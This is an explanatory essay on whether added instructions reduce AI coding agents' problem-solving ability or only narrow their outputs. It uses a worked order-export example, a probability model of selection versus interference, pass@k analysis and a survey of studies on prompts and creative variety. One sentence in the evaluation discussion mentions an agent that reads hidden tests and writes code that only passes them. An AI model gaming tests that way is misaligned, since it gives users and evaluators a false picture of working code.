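# Do Added Instructions Make AI Agents Less Capable, or Only More Predictable?

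## The claim and the terms it uses

AI agents are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser. People steer them with written instructions, which accumulate because people usually respond to a mistake by adding a rule against it. A constraint is an instruction that rules out some outputs the model could otherwise have given. Some people who write these instructions think every constraint makes an agent more predictable but worse at open-ended problem solving. Others think constraints only narrow the output to what somebody wanted in the first place.

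Suppose an online shop lets business customers download their past orders as a spreadsheet, and the download fails for the largest of them. A programmer could hand the job to an agent as a bare goal, as a goal with acceptance criteria, or as a goal with a method and some prohibitions:

- "The order export times out for large customers. Fix it."
- "The order export times out for large customers. Fix it. An export of 100,000 orders should finish within 30 seconds, and the file must keep its present columns."
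- "The order export times out for large customers. Fix it by fetching the orders in batches of 1,000. Write the tests first. Do not change the database, do not add new libraries and do not write comments."

Whether the prompt with the method is a good one depends on why the export is slow, which the prompt's author may not know. If the program fetches orders one at a time, fetching them in batches will fix the problem, and the prompt saves the agent from having to search for that fix. If the database lacks an index (a lookup table for finding one customer's orders without reading through everybody's), batches will not help, and the prompt forbids adding the index. The prompt that gives only the goal allows either fix, but it also allows the agent to speed up the export by dropping half the columns.

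An agent such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, responds to any of these prompts by opening files, running commands, editing the code, reading the errors and trying again. According to Anthropic's guide to the tool, an agent with no check to run stops when the work looks done. The 30-second limit both describes the result and provides a check, since the agent can time its export against it.

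The request is only part of what the model reads. The product's developer also writes a system prompt, standing text that is placed before every user request. Many software projects also keep a context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with standing instructions for coding agents. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, points out in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that such text has to serve many requests its author cannot foresee. A ban on comments may suit the export job, but in a context file it also applies to next month's job, where intricate code may need a paragraph of explanation.

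The same prompt can also give different outputs on different runs. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one, a step called sampling. With an agent, small differences compound. One run happens to open the database code first and finds the missing index, while another starts in the export code and never looks further. A prompt therefore has a success rate, and a single run gives little information about it.

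To estimate that rate, researchers run each prompt repeatedly and score the results with hidden tests, which run after the agent has finished and which it never sees. An agent that could read the tests might write code that passes them and does nothing else. But hidden tests skew the comparison between prompts when they check things that only some of the prompts mentioned. *Being a Long Prompter* (2026), a post from the University of Washington's programming-languages group (UW PLSE), objects to reviewers who ask a new model for a satellite tracker in one sentence and then mark it down for a plain interface. In the export example, a hidden test of the 30-second limit would favour the prompt that states the limit, and part of that prompt's higher score would come from telling the agent what the test checks.

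### Two strengths of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that every instruction reduces a model's ability to solve problems, and the weak version is that instructions only narrow its outputs. Narrowing means that the model gives a smaller range of outputs, whether or not its success rate changes. Capability loss means that an instruction lowers the share of tasks the model solves, in one attempt or in many.

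If the strong version is right, each added line lowers the chance that a single attempt succeeds, even if every correct answer would satisfy that line anyway. For example, "The file must keep its present columns" would make a working export less likely, even though no sensible repair touches the columns. If the weak version is right, a line like that doesn't change the success rate, and a line that rules out wrong answers raises it. An instruction would then lower the success rate only if it ruled out right answers, as the ban on database changes does when the index is missing.

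If the strong version is true, the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in, say, a hundred runs should fall too, because repetition does not restore a lost ability. If the weak version is true, the runs become more alike, so each further run is less likely to solve a task that the others missed. An instruction that sends every run down the usual route can therefore raise the success rate of one attempt and still lose a few tasks over a hundred runs, because the agent used to solve those tasks only by some rare route. Losing those tasks counts as capability loss, even though nothing has disturbed the model's work along the way.

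The strong version of the claim implies that removing an instruction never hurts and normally helps. The weak version implies that removing it makes the agent's answers more varied again, and that the success rate may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on which answers the instruction was excluding.

Each version can therefore be refuted fairly cleanly. The strong version fails as a universal law if removing even one instruction lowers the success rate. Such instructions are easy to imagine. For example, a project's tests may fail unless some other program is running, and a context file may be the only place that mentions it. The weak version fails if performance drops under a self-evident constraint, meaning one that the model's own correct answer had already met before anyone stated it. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports experiments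 that isolate this case and show a drop. Neither version, then, seems to hold for all instructions, and the open questions are which instructions reduce performance and by how much.

### Who has argued what

The claim has no canonical source. The milder half, that added instructions only make agents more predictable, is older. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) described prompting GPT-3 as constraining its behaviour. They argued that GPT-3's probabilities cover the ways any person might continue a text, so a good prompt has to be inconsistent with unwanted continuations. For example, when asked to translate a French sentence, GPT-3 often continued in French. Labelling one line "French:" and the next "English:" left a translation as the only reasonable continuation.

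Nothing in that account implies that constraints make a model less capable, but one result in the same paper fits it poorly. Adding one solved example to the labelled format cut the larger model's translation score from 33.3 to 27.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. GPT-3 had treated the content of the example as part of a continuing story. With ten examples, the score returned to 33.4. An example is not quite an instruction, but extra guidance could evidently lower a model's performance as early as 2021.

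*CP-Agent* (August 2025) appears to contain the earliest explicit statement of the tradeoff for agents. It describes an agent that turns problems written in plain language into formal models for a solver program. A short prompt did better than an earlier 800-line one, and the paper concludes that "excessive instruction might reduce the agent's ability to solve problems effectively". The "might" is warranted because an 800-line prompt differs from a short one in many ways besides its number of instructions. An undated page of Anthropic's documentation, on a mode in which Claude reasons at length before it answers, may be older. It recommends general instructions over step-by-step ones because the model's creativity may exceed a human's ability to prescribe the best way of thinking.

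*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, October 2025) found that the effect of added instructions can depend on the model. Khan gave OpenAI models school arithmetic problems with either a plain request to think step by step or strict rules to use only the numbers given and no outside common sense. GPT-4o got 97 of 100 problems right with the rules and 93 with the plain request. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests will not come. GPT-4o applied the discount twice without the rules, but with them it read the sentence literally and answered correctly. GPT-5 did worse with the same rules, scoring 94.00% against 96.36% on 1,317 problems, which Khan attributes to the model being too literal.

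This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The gain on GPT-4o amounts to four problems, and Khan ran each prompt only once per problem. The prompt also combined the rules with a persona ("a pure mathematical reasoning engine") and a required answer format, so we can't tell from the experiment which line caused the harm.

People who build agents had begun to move in the same direction. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared two versions of Claude Code's system prompt in September 2025 and found that the newer one was slightly shorter (169 lines, down from 188) and had softened some rigid rules into guidelines. By July 2026 Anthropic had cut the prompt by more than 80% for its newest models, and Shihipar wrote that the company had been "overconstraining" Claude Code. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), a public conversation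 that the programmer Simon Willison hosted that month, Shihipar added that removing examples had helped because the model was more creative than the examples. His colleague Cat Wu described a different problem, which is that some instructions are right only nine times in ten. For example, a rule to verify every change to a user interface is usually sound, but it doesn't suit a user who wants one word replaced quickly.

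Sources outside Anthropic are blunter. exe.dev, a company with its own coding agent, argues that most system prompts and context files should go, because models now exercise good judgement on the spot and nobody can write a good set of rules in advance. The trade site i-SCOOP comes closest to the strong version of the claim: "Treat every instruction as costing something." Both make exceptions. The exe.dev writer keeps a three-line context file that begins with an absolute ban on pushing code to a shared repository. i-SCOOP urges readers to add background generously, and accepts tight constraints where another program needs a fixed format or the law requires exact wording.

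The opposite advice is at least as common, and some of it comes from the same company. "The more precise your instructions, the fewer corrections you'll need," Anthropic tells users of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* compares the model to a brilliant new employee who does not know how the office works. (The amount of detail in a prompt is its prompt specificity, whereas specificity alone is a statistical term for the share of cases needing no action in which an agent holds back.)

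Hodgson (2025), in *Why Your AI Coding Assistant Keeps Doing It Wrong*, gives the reasoning behind this advice. When a problem has many legitimate solutions, an agent is unlikely to choose the one the team would have picked, so the programmer should narrow the options. For example, when asking for first and last names in separate columns, Hodgson would also tell the agent to carry over the existing data and keep every step compatible with the running system. UW PLSE goes further, arguing that verbosity does more good than harm and that even needless implementation details are usually harmless. The author dictates long, rambling prompts, has an agent turn them into an engineering guide of 500 lines or more, corrects the guide, and only then asks for code. Nadeau (2026), in *Constrain the Agent, Not the User*, reports building an emulator of an old games console, which required reproducing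 three chips and exact timing, and credits the right constraints with making the agent both accurate and autonomous.

Most of this evidence is people's accounts of what worked for them, and much of the disagreement goes away when one looks at which instructions they added or deleted. Hodgson adds requirements and facts, such as which caching software the team uses. Shihipar deletes blanket rules about comments and documents. Anthropic's advice also depends on where the instructions go. It recommends being precise in the request, which concerns one job, and keeping a line in the context file only if removing it would cause mistakes.

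### Five kinds of instruction

It is more useful, then, to ask about the cost of a particular kind of instruction than about instructions in general.

| Kind | Example for the order export | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and acceptance criteria | "An export of 100,000 orders should finish within 30 seconds." | Shut out unwanted results and give the agent a check to run |
| Facts | "The orders table has no index on customer number." | Supply knowledge that the agent would otherwise have to find or guess |
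| Limits on form | "Do not write comments." | Restrict how the output looks, whatever the code does |
| Prescribed methods | "Fetch the orders in batches of 1,000." | Save a search if the method is right, block the solution if it is wrong |
| Generic instructions | "Make no mistakes." | Shift effort or caution, or do nothing |

A generic instruction contains no method, fact or limit specific to the task. Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its advice on context files. It recommends keeping facts that an agent cannot infer (such as that an old-looking directory is still in use), the commands that check the work, the team's choice between reasonable options, and hard limits such as never logging customer data. It recommends deleting "write clean, maintainable code" and "take a deep breath". Some generic instructions can be made specific. For example, "handle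 errors appropriately" can be replaced with a testable acceptance criterion, such as a list of which failure should return which error code.

Microsoft and UW PLSE disagree about prescribing methods. Microsoft warns that rigid procedures can make an agent explore needlessly, as "read every file before making a change" would, while UW PLSE sees little harm in extra implementation detail. Neither post includes measurements.

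Prohibitions can be instructions of several kinds, so they are not a separate kind. "Do not change the columns" is an acceptance criterion, since the customers' own software may depend on them. "Do not write comments" limits form. "Do not change the database" is a prescribed method stated negatively, because it rules out one way to reach the goal and leaves the agent to find another, if there is one.

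## A probability model of narrowing and loss

A ban on database changes hurts the order export only if the agent would otherwise sometimes have added an index. The harm from an instruction therefore depends on what the agent would have done without it, which a simple probability model can describe. The model is an aid to reasoning, not a published result, and its numbers for the export are invented.

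### Selection and interference

Let x be the task and S the set of correct outputs. The agent's success rate is P(S | x), the share of its outputs that are correct. When a constraint is added, let C be the set of outputs that satisfy it. For "Fetch the orders in batches", C contains every repair that uses batches, whether or not it works.

A perfect follower of the constraint would never give an output outside C but would otherwise behave as before. One could imitate it with rejection sampling, which means running the agent without the constraint and discarding every output that breaks it. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), this reproduces the model's own distribution, conditional on the constraint, but takes very long when few outputs qualify. The surviving outputs keep their relative odds, so if one was five times as likely as another before,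 it still is. *AdapTrack* (2025) aims for this property in constrained code generation. The perfect follower's success rate is P(S | x, C), the share of correct outputs among those that satisfy the constraint.

A real language model doesn't throw anything away. It reads the words of the constraint, c, and then writes from a new distribution, q, which may differ from the perfect follower's in any number of ways. The total change in its success rate splits into two parts:

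q(S | x, c) − P(S | x) = [P(S | x, C) − P(S | x)] + [q(S | x, c) − P(S | x, C)]

The first bracket is the effect of selection, and its sign follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(S | x, C) / P(S | x) = P(C | x, S) / P(C | x)

Selection raises the success rate when correct outputs satisfy the constraint more often than outputs in general do, and lowers it when they do so less often. If every correct output satisfies the constraint, as with "The file must keep its present columns", selection cannot lower the success rate.

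The second bracket is the gap between the real model and the perfect follower, and it measures interference when it is negative. The weak version of the claim about instructions is that this bracket is always zero, while the strong version requires it to always be negative enough to outweigh any gain from selection. Self-evident constraints are a good test for interference because selection can't explain a drop in performance under them.

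Software can also enforce a constraint by blocking forbidden tokens as the model writes, but this doesn't produce a perfect follower either. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes three random binary digits under a rule that exactly one must be 1. The outputs 001, 010 and 100 should each come up a third of the time, but with blocking, 100 comes up half the time. The software doesn't look ahead to count the valid endings, so the first digit is still 1 half the time, and the other two must then be 0.

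### The order export in numbers

Suppose the agent has three ways to repair the export.

| Repair | How often the agent chooses it | How often it then works | Contribution to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the orders in batches | 70% | 60% | 42 points |
| Trim the query to the columns the file needs | 25% | 40% | 10 points |
| Add an index | 5% | 90% | 4.5 points |

Without further instructions, the agent succeeds 56.5% of the time. Adding "Fetch the orders in batches" raises this to 60% if the agent always follows it, so selection contributes 3.5 points. But suppose the instruction also makes batching less reliable, perhaps because the agent now uses batches where they aren't needed, and batching works only 50% of the time. Interference then lowers the success rate by 10 points, for a net change of −6.5 points.

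Comparing the two prompts gives only the total change, −6.5 points. Separating narrowing from loss also requires the success rate of the runs that used batches without being instructed to. If 700 of 1,000 uninstructed runs used batches and 420 of those succeeded, the perfect follower's success rate is 60%, and the instructed agent's is ten points lower.

For a perfect follower, "Add an index" raises success to 90%. "Do not use batches" lowers it to 48.3%, because the worst repair is still five times as likely as the other remaining one, so most runs now use it. "Do not change the database" lowers success by less than two points, because the agent rarely added an index anyway.

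### One attempt and many attempts

That last ban appears harmless only because batches often work. On a harder export, where only an index helps, an unrestricted agent succeeds on 4.5% of attempts (it chooses the index 5% of the time, and the index works 90% of the time). Over twenty attempts, it succeeds at least once about 60% of the time (1 − 0.955^20). With the ban, or with an order to use batches, it never succeeds, however often it tries.

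Researchers call the chance that one attempt succeeds pass@1, and the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Because a benchmark score averages these probabilities over many tasks, one instruction can raise the pass@1 score and lower the pass@k score.

For example, suppose 90 of 100 exports are like the one in the table and 10 can be repaired only with an index. If an agent always follows an instruction to use batches, its pass@1 rises from 51.3% to 54%. By the fourth attempt the free agent has overtaken it, and after twenty attempts has solved 96% of the tasks on average, against 90% for the instructed agent. The instructed agent falls behind because the instruction removes the only repair that works on the ten hard exports, even though the example includes no interference.

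Narrowing therefore hurts most where the right approach is rare. Lowering the chance of success on each attempt from 4.5% to 3.5% cuts pass@20 from 60% to 51%, whereas lowering it from 56.5% to 55.5% makes no visible difference, because twenty attempts almost always include a success either way. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) illustrates this with two hypothetical sets of solutions to three problems. The first set solves the problems with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and the second with 5%, 10% and 25%. On one attempt, the first set averages 53% and the second 13%, but with twenty attempts the first reaches 67% and the second 84%.

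In practice, pass@k has to be estimated from a limited number of runs. The usual method comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). An experimenter runs the prompt n times, counts the m correct outputs, and works out the chance that k outputs picked from the n include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − (n − m choose k) / (n choose k)

With 5 correct outputs in 100, this gives a pass@20 of 68%. Putting the observed 5% into the simpler formula gives 64%, and that formula underestimates pass@20 on average. Both formulas assume independent attempts, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, so neither suits an agent that keeps notes from one attempt to the next.

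A high pass@k is useful only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. A programmer can time twenty exports and keep the one that finishes in 30 seconds. Without such a check, the programmer could not tell the one indexed version from the nineteen others that look just as finished, so pass@1 would be the better guide.

### Experiments on prompts and variety

The calculation assumes that a model first settles on an approach and then carries it out. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, describe language models in much the same way. They adapt a pretrained model into a router, which picks a strategy, and a generator, which uses it to write a solution. On tasks such as sorting a list or finding a path through a grid, they could read the strategy from the original model's internal states before training the router. So the division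 seems to correspond to something in the model, at least on small tasks with clearly distinct methods.

*The Invisible Lottery* (Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the export example. The researchers gave 15 model configurations 11 programming tasks, each with several valid algorithms, and added short cues to the prompts, such as a persona or a remark about memory. Among the five commercial models, changing the cue within one category shifted the share of programs using some algorithm by a median of 40 percentage points. This narrowing often caused no loss. When the task was to visit every node of a tree, the share of recursive programs ranged from 0% with a request to save memory to 89% with a request for readability, and nearly all the programs passed their tests.

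The choice of algorithm did matter on another task, computing Fibonacci numbers. With a computer science professor persona, 43% of programs used matrix exponentiation, a fast but intricate method, and 80% of programs passed. With a junior developer persona, no program used that method and all of them passed.

Even irrelevant text narrowed the model's choice of approach. On the Fibonacci task, 35% of programs used a particular memory-saving method when the prompt had no cue, compared with 68–84% when it contained a placebo such as a team name. A team name rules out no program, so a perfect follower would ignore it. The second bracket therefore has to cover unrequested changes in which approach the model picks, as well as changes in how well it carries out that approach.

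In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of variety over many attempts. They took 469 mathematics problems with at least three workable approaches, had models solve each problem by following written plans, and assembled equal-sized sets of solutions that followed one, two or four plans. Average solution quality was the same in every set. With 16 solutions, GPT-4o-mini's pass@16 rose from 83.9% with one plan to 89.2% with four, and Llama-3.2-3B's rose from 69.3% to 77.0%.

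The probability model predicts this gain. Suppose one plan solves a problem 90% of the time and another never does. If four attempts all use one plan picked at random, at least one succeeds about half the time. If two attempts use each plan, at least one succeeds 99% of the time, although the average success rate per attempt is the same. However, Lee and colleagues tested for the gain under favourable conditions, on problems they had selected for having several workable plans. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, the gain fell from 5.3 points to 2.1. The experiment also compared several prescribed plans with one prescribed plan, not with a free prompt.

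A rare approach is worth keeping only if the model can carry it out. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a small model to look for different approaches and another to present one approach in different formats. The first copy scored 11.7 points higher than the second on problems where the model could carry out the alternative approaches. On 30 problems where it could not, the advantage was 3.5 points, which chance could explain.

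Instructions can also widen the range of outputs if each attempt gets a different one. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) tested five general hints, such as asking what symmetry a problem has, on competition mathematics with two sizes of Qwen3. Two Claude models generated candidate hints, and the larger Qwen3 model selected from them.

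| Model and prompt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, no hints | 8.0% | 51.2% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, hints | 7.7% | 54.4% |
| 4 billion parameters, no hints | 14.4% | 63.3% |
| 4 billion parameters, hints | 14.1% | 55.8% |

The hints had almost no effect on either model's success in single attempts, but over 256 attempts they helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one. The benchmarks have only 120 questions in total, so these changes amount to about four more questions solved by the smaller model and nine fewer by the larger. Still, they show that an unchanged pass@1 is poor evidence that an instruction has no effect.

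Training can narrow a model in the same way an instruction can. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) raised the smaller model's pass@1 from 8.0% to 10.4% but lowered its pass@256 from 51.2% to 48.3%. The effect is not uniform, however. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that after training on mathematics, the number of questions solved at least once on a 30-question exam rose from 23 to 25 for a Qwen model but fell from 20 to 18 for a Gemma model. The paper traces such changes to questions the model rarely solves, where training changes how likely the model is to use one strategy over another.

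Coordinating a model's attempts seems to work better than leaving their variety to chance. In *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026), small models that had learned to spread their attempts over complementary outlines beat repeated sampling by up to 13.4 points on pass@64. However, *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) found that pass@1 was 0.9–1.6 points higher when one prompt was repeated than when it was varied. The two results are compatible, since a reworded prompt may well lead to the same algorithm.

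Models produce less variety under free prompts than one might expect, so added instructions have less to remove. *DivAlgo* (2026) compared programs by Gemini 3.8 Flash with equal numbers of human solutions. On a measure of the number of effectively different solutions, the model scored about 4 and the humans about 13. An instruction can't remove an approach that the model practically never tries, and a prompt that names the approach may be the only way to get it.

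Asking for variety can also make some models solve fewer problems. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 80 competition problems, with either a plain request for one solution or a request for as many distinct strategies as possible. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 did about equally well either way. Claude Opus 4.6 solved eight problems only with the plain request and one only with the request for several strategies, even though the scoring for several strategies was more lenient, requiring only one correct answer.

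### Where the probability model fails

The perfect follower's 60% comes from runs in which the agent chose batches without being told to, perhaps after reading code that suited them. An instruction to use batches also applies to runs in which the agent would have read something else and chosen differently. Batches may work less often in those runs, even if the instruction doesn't interfere with the agent's work. Some of the second bracket may therefore reflect a poor match between method and circumstances rather than interference.

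Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a gap of this kind. They extracted strategies from correct human and model solutions to competition problems and gave them, one at a time, to two small reasoning models. How often a strategy appeared in the solutions poorly predicted how much it helped as an instruction. The source also mattered. Advice to split a problem into cases tended to work better when it came from a model's solution, while advice to look for similar triangles tended to work better when it came from a human's.

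The success rate of an approach can even depend on the wording that led the model to it. When Narula and colleagues gave GPT-5 the professor persona, it attempted matrix exponentiation in four of five runs and failed all five. When they asked for matrix exponentiation by name, it used the method in all five runs and passed every time. Five runs is a small sample, but in 120 trials that named an algorithm, across three models and three tasks, every program passed and all but two used the named algorithm. Naming a method the model can execute evidently doesn't have to hurt its performance.

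Agents also revise their approach during a run, whereas the calculation allows only one choice per run. Suppose the agent can time its export against the 30-second limit and never repeats a failed repair. On the hard export, it will reach the index by its third try, so a single run succeeds 90% of the time instead of 4.5%. Ordering the agent to use batches lowers that rate to zero, because the agent can no longer search for the repair that works. "Try batches first" would only add some time. A wrong prescribed method can therefore reduce success more when the agent is better at checking its own work.

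The calculation also leaves out instructions that tell the model something new. In the calculation, a perfect follower only filters outputs that the model would have produced anyway, but a fact about the database can make possible a repair that the model would not have found in any free run. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) varied the detail in programming prompts and traced the gains mainly to exact descriptions of inputs and outputs, the handling of edge cases (unusual inputs such as an empty list), and step-by-step breakdowns.

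However, extra detail about edge cases does not always help. In one Python test in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026), a more structured system prompt raised pass@1 from 20.9% to 24.4%, while one that stressed edge cases lowered it to 17.0%. One plausible explanation is that a general instruction to cover edge cases does not specify which ones matter, unlike an instruction on how to treat an empty list.

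Finally, an instruction can change how long a model works, which affects every approach. Dilkes and colleagues cut off each answer at about 4,000 tokens, and 21.6% of the larger model's answers without hints ran past that limit. They say the limit is why hints did not widen that model's coverage. A hint that leads to a longer solution can therefore lower the score even when the approach is sound, and the same hint might help if the limit were higher.

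## Variety and originality in creative tasks

A request for a story or a product idea has no set of correct outputs, so researchers replace the success rate with scores for how many ideas a model gives, how unusual they are and how much they differ from one another. The same instruction can raise some of these scores and lower others.

### The Alternate Uses Task

Many experiments use the Alternate Uses Task, a test psychologists developed for people, which asks for unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a plastic bottle. Fluency is the number of valid ideas, and originality is how unusual they are, as rated by people or, increasingly, by a language model. Diversity is how much the ideas differ from one another. For example, a list of forty kinds of flowerpot made from the bottle would score high on fluency but low on diversity. Researchers usually measure diversity with software that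 turns each idea into an embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and averages the distances between pairs.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used the task to measure how much the prompt matters. They gave 12 models 10 different prompts about a plastic bottle, collected 100 responses to each combination, and had an automated scorer rate the originality of every idea from 1 to 5. They then estimated how much of the variation in the 12,000 responses came from each source.

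| Source of variation | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |

These shares depend on which prompts and models the researchers chose. Four of the ten prompts were minor variations, such as a version full of typing errors, and more varied prompts would probably have accounted for a larger share. Prompts account for only 4.2% of the variation in fluency, even though one of them cut the average number of ideas by almost two-thirds. The share is small because the models differ so much in how many ideas they produce, from about 11 per response to more than 150.

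| Prompt | Average originality | Average number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.49 | 57.6 |
| One example | 3.48 | 49.5 |
| "Think step by step" | 3.46 | 61.3 |
| No titles or colons | 3.51 | 46.3 |
| Avoid generic ideas and repeated themes | 3.81 | 24.3 |
| Think across art, survival, science fiction and so on | 3.88 | 55.4 |
| "You are the most creative person on the planet" | 3.89 | 20.5 |

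A model can raise its average originality by leaving out its least original ideas, and the two prompts that shortened the lists most may have worked partly this way. But the prompt that suggested several fields raised originality about as much and hardly shortened the lists, so it must have changed the ideas themselves.

The ban on titles and colons, a limit on form, left originality unchanged, but the share of ideas that appeared only once fell by 5.9 percentage points. More than 100 ideas were exact duplicates of common suggestions such as building a miniature greenhouse. Haase and colleagues conclude that restricting the syntax also restricted the ideas. Some of this drop may reflect wording rather than ideas, because two models that both suggest a greenhouse are more likely to match word for word when neither can add a title.

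### Two opposed arguments about constraints

One argument is that constraints rule out unusual ideas. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) describes this as a drop in entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an output is. Specifying a style or a camera angle leaves fewer possible images.

The opposite argument is that a model without constraints gives its most common answer, and a constraint can lead it to a different one. *Echoes in AI* (2025) found that plot elements in model-written stories often recurred when a model wrote the story again, while human stories contained many elements that the models rarely or never produced.

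The probability model from the previous section shows that both arguments can be right. Suppose an AI model suggests a planter 80% of the time and each of twenty other uses 1% of the time. By an entropy-based count, this is as varied as choosing evenly among three ideas. Banning planters leaves twenty equally likely ideas, so variety rises from three to twenty. But if only two of the other uses involve gardening, asking for a gardening use gives the planter 98% of the probability, and variety falls to just over one. The entropy argument holds on average over the details a prompt might contain, but a particular detail can increase variety.

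*CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024) is a story-writing benchmark based on the idea that constraints force novelty. A model asked for a story about a dragon can retell the best dragon story in its training data, but it has fewer stories to copy if the story must also involve love and the sea. The researchers therefore increased the number of constraints in steps, from 7 to 39. GPT-4 first wrote a story without seeing the constraints, and then six small models revised it to satisfy them in about 500 words.

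In Atmakuru and colleagues' study, stories got worse as the number of constraints grew. From 7 to 39 constraints, the share satisfied fell by about 35% for LLaMA-2 and about 20% for Gemma. Diversity hardly changed for most models. The researchers treat a slow decline in quality as a sign of creativity, but they did not compare the stories with the training data. The decline could also come from a lack of space, since 39 constraints in a 500-word story leave about 13 words for each.

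One of their results does fit the idea that models retell stories. Training on human preferences clearly improved the model OLMo when there were 7 constraints, but made almost no difference when there were 31 or 39. One would expect this if such training mostly helps a model pick good stories from those it has already seen.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared outputs with training data, using models whose training data is public. They measured originality as the share of short word sequences that never appear in that data, and used GPT-4o to score quality. One prompt banned the concepts that the model had used in earlier attempts, such as a theme or a character's development. For story endings, the ban raised the share of unseen six-word sequences from 68% to 73%, but lowered quality from 0.85 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. For problems that require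 improvising with household objects, quality fell from 0.62 to 0.56 and originality did not rise. Banning a model's usual ideas apparently helps only if it has other good ones. The model in this test had only 7 billion parameters, so a stronger model might lose less quality.

In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on 81 design briefs with 25 prompts. Short prompts that asked for wild or unconventional ideas generally produced more novelty than elaborate prompts based on established creativity methods. Adding a surprising adjective to a brief made the ideas more novel but less diverse. The adjective seems to have moved the models to an unfamiliar topic, where their ideas clustered. The scores do not cover usefulness, and they measure novelty as distance from the ideas that plain prompts produced, which favors prompts that ask for wild ideas.

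Asking models for variety may change the wording of their output more than the substance. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) examined essay feedback and mathematics problems written by models. An instruction to be diverse reduced the average similarity of outputs from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash by 28%, but it mainly enlarged the vocabulary and left the mix of teaching forms largely unchanged.

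### Longer prompts and added context

The image study isolated the effect of detail by cutting long prompts to their first sentence or first three sentences. In every model, the full prompts produced the least varied images.

The evidence for text is less uniform. Morain and Ventura (2025), in *Is Prompt Engineering the Creativity Knob for Large Language Models?*, had GPT-4o write jokes, poems, six-word stories and very short fiction. The average distance between pieces was 0.493 with basic prompts, 0.447 with longer handwritten prompts and 0.376 with prompts written by an automatic optimiser. Much of the drop came from six-word stories, where the optimiser's prompt specified themes of love, loss or transformation and the distance fell from 0.392 to 0.185. The optimised prompt made almost no difference to the variety of poems, and the handwritten prompt made six-word stories slightly more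 varied. The content of the added instructions seems to have mattered more than their length.

Models' writing loses some variety before anyone adds an instruction. Chat software wraps each request in markers that show who is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested five small models with and without these markers, and all five wrote more varied stories without them. On one set of story openings, removing the markers doubled Llama-3-8B's diversity score from 0.19 to 0.38.

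Detailed instructions can also increase variety if they change from one attempt to the next. In *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026), giving GPT-5-mini varied outlines for writing tasks raised a diversity score from 4.96 to 8.71, while quality rose slightly, from 8.59 to 8.73. Each outline presumably restricts its own story, but in a different way from the others.

In *How Context Injection Shapes Creativity in LLM-Generated Alternative Uses*, Wong, Goes and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of context instead. They asked four open-weight models (ones anyone can download) to list 20 uses for each of six objects: bamboo, chopsticks, a fork, a shoe, soap and a teapot. Each request included a different snippet of about 50 words describing the object itself, something related to it, something unrelated, or a word chosen at random.

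The best kind of context depended on the measure. Random snippets raised novelty the most, from 69.0 to 85.4 out of 100, while facts about the object raised the value score from 71.9 to 82.3. Only unrelated snippets significantly increased the number of categories, from 9.4 to 12.4.

The sample answers suggest that some of these gains may have come from simply including a surprising noun from the snippet. After a snippet about the virginal, an early keyboard instrument, one model proposed plucking its strings with a fork, but added that this would not produce the intended sound. After a snippet about pitchforks, a model described using a pitchfork as a weapon, which is not a use for a table fork. The models that produced the answers also scored them, and there were no human judges. The prompts with snippets also asked for a "new answer", whereas the plain prompt asked only for "an answer".

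An instruction can also increase one kind of variety while reducing another. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas, one at a time, in each of many separate sessions. Giving each session the persona of a different ordinary person made the sessions differ more from one another, but made the ideas within each session more alike. The researchers countered this by having the model write short titles, revise them to be more distinct, and then expand them into full ideas. Combining this procedure with the personas produced more diverse ideas than human participants gave.

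### How examples pull outputs toward themselves

People tend to copy examples even when they try not to. Deng and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants borrowed from examples after the experimenters told them not to.

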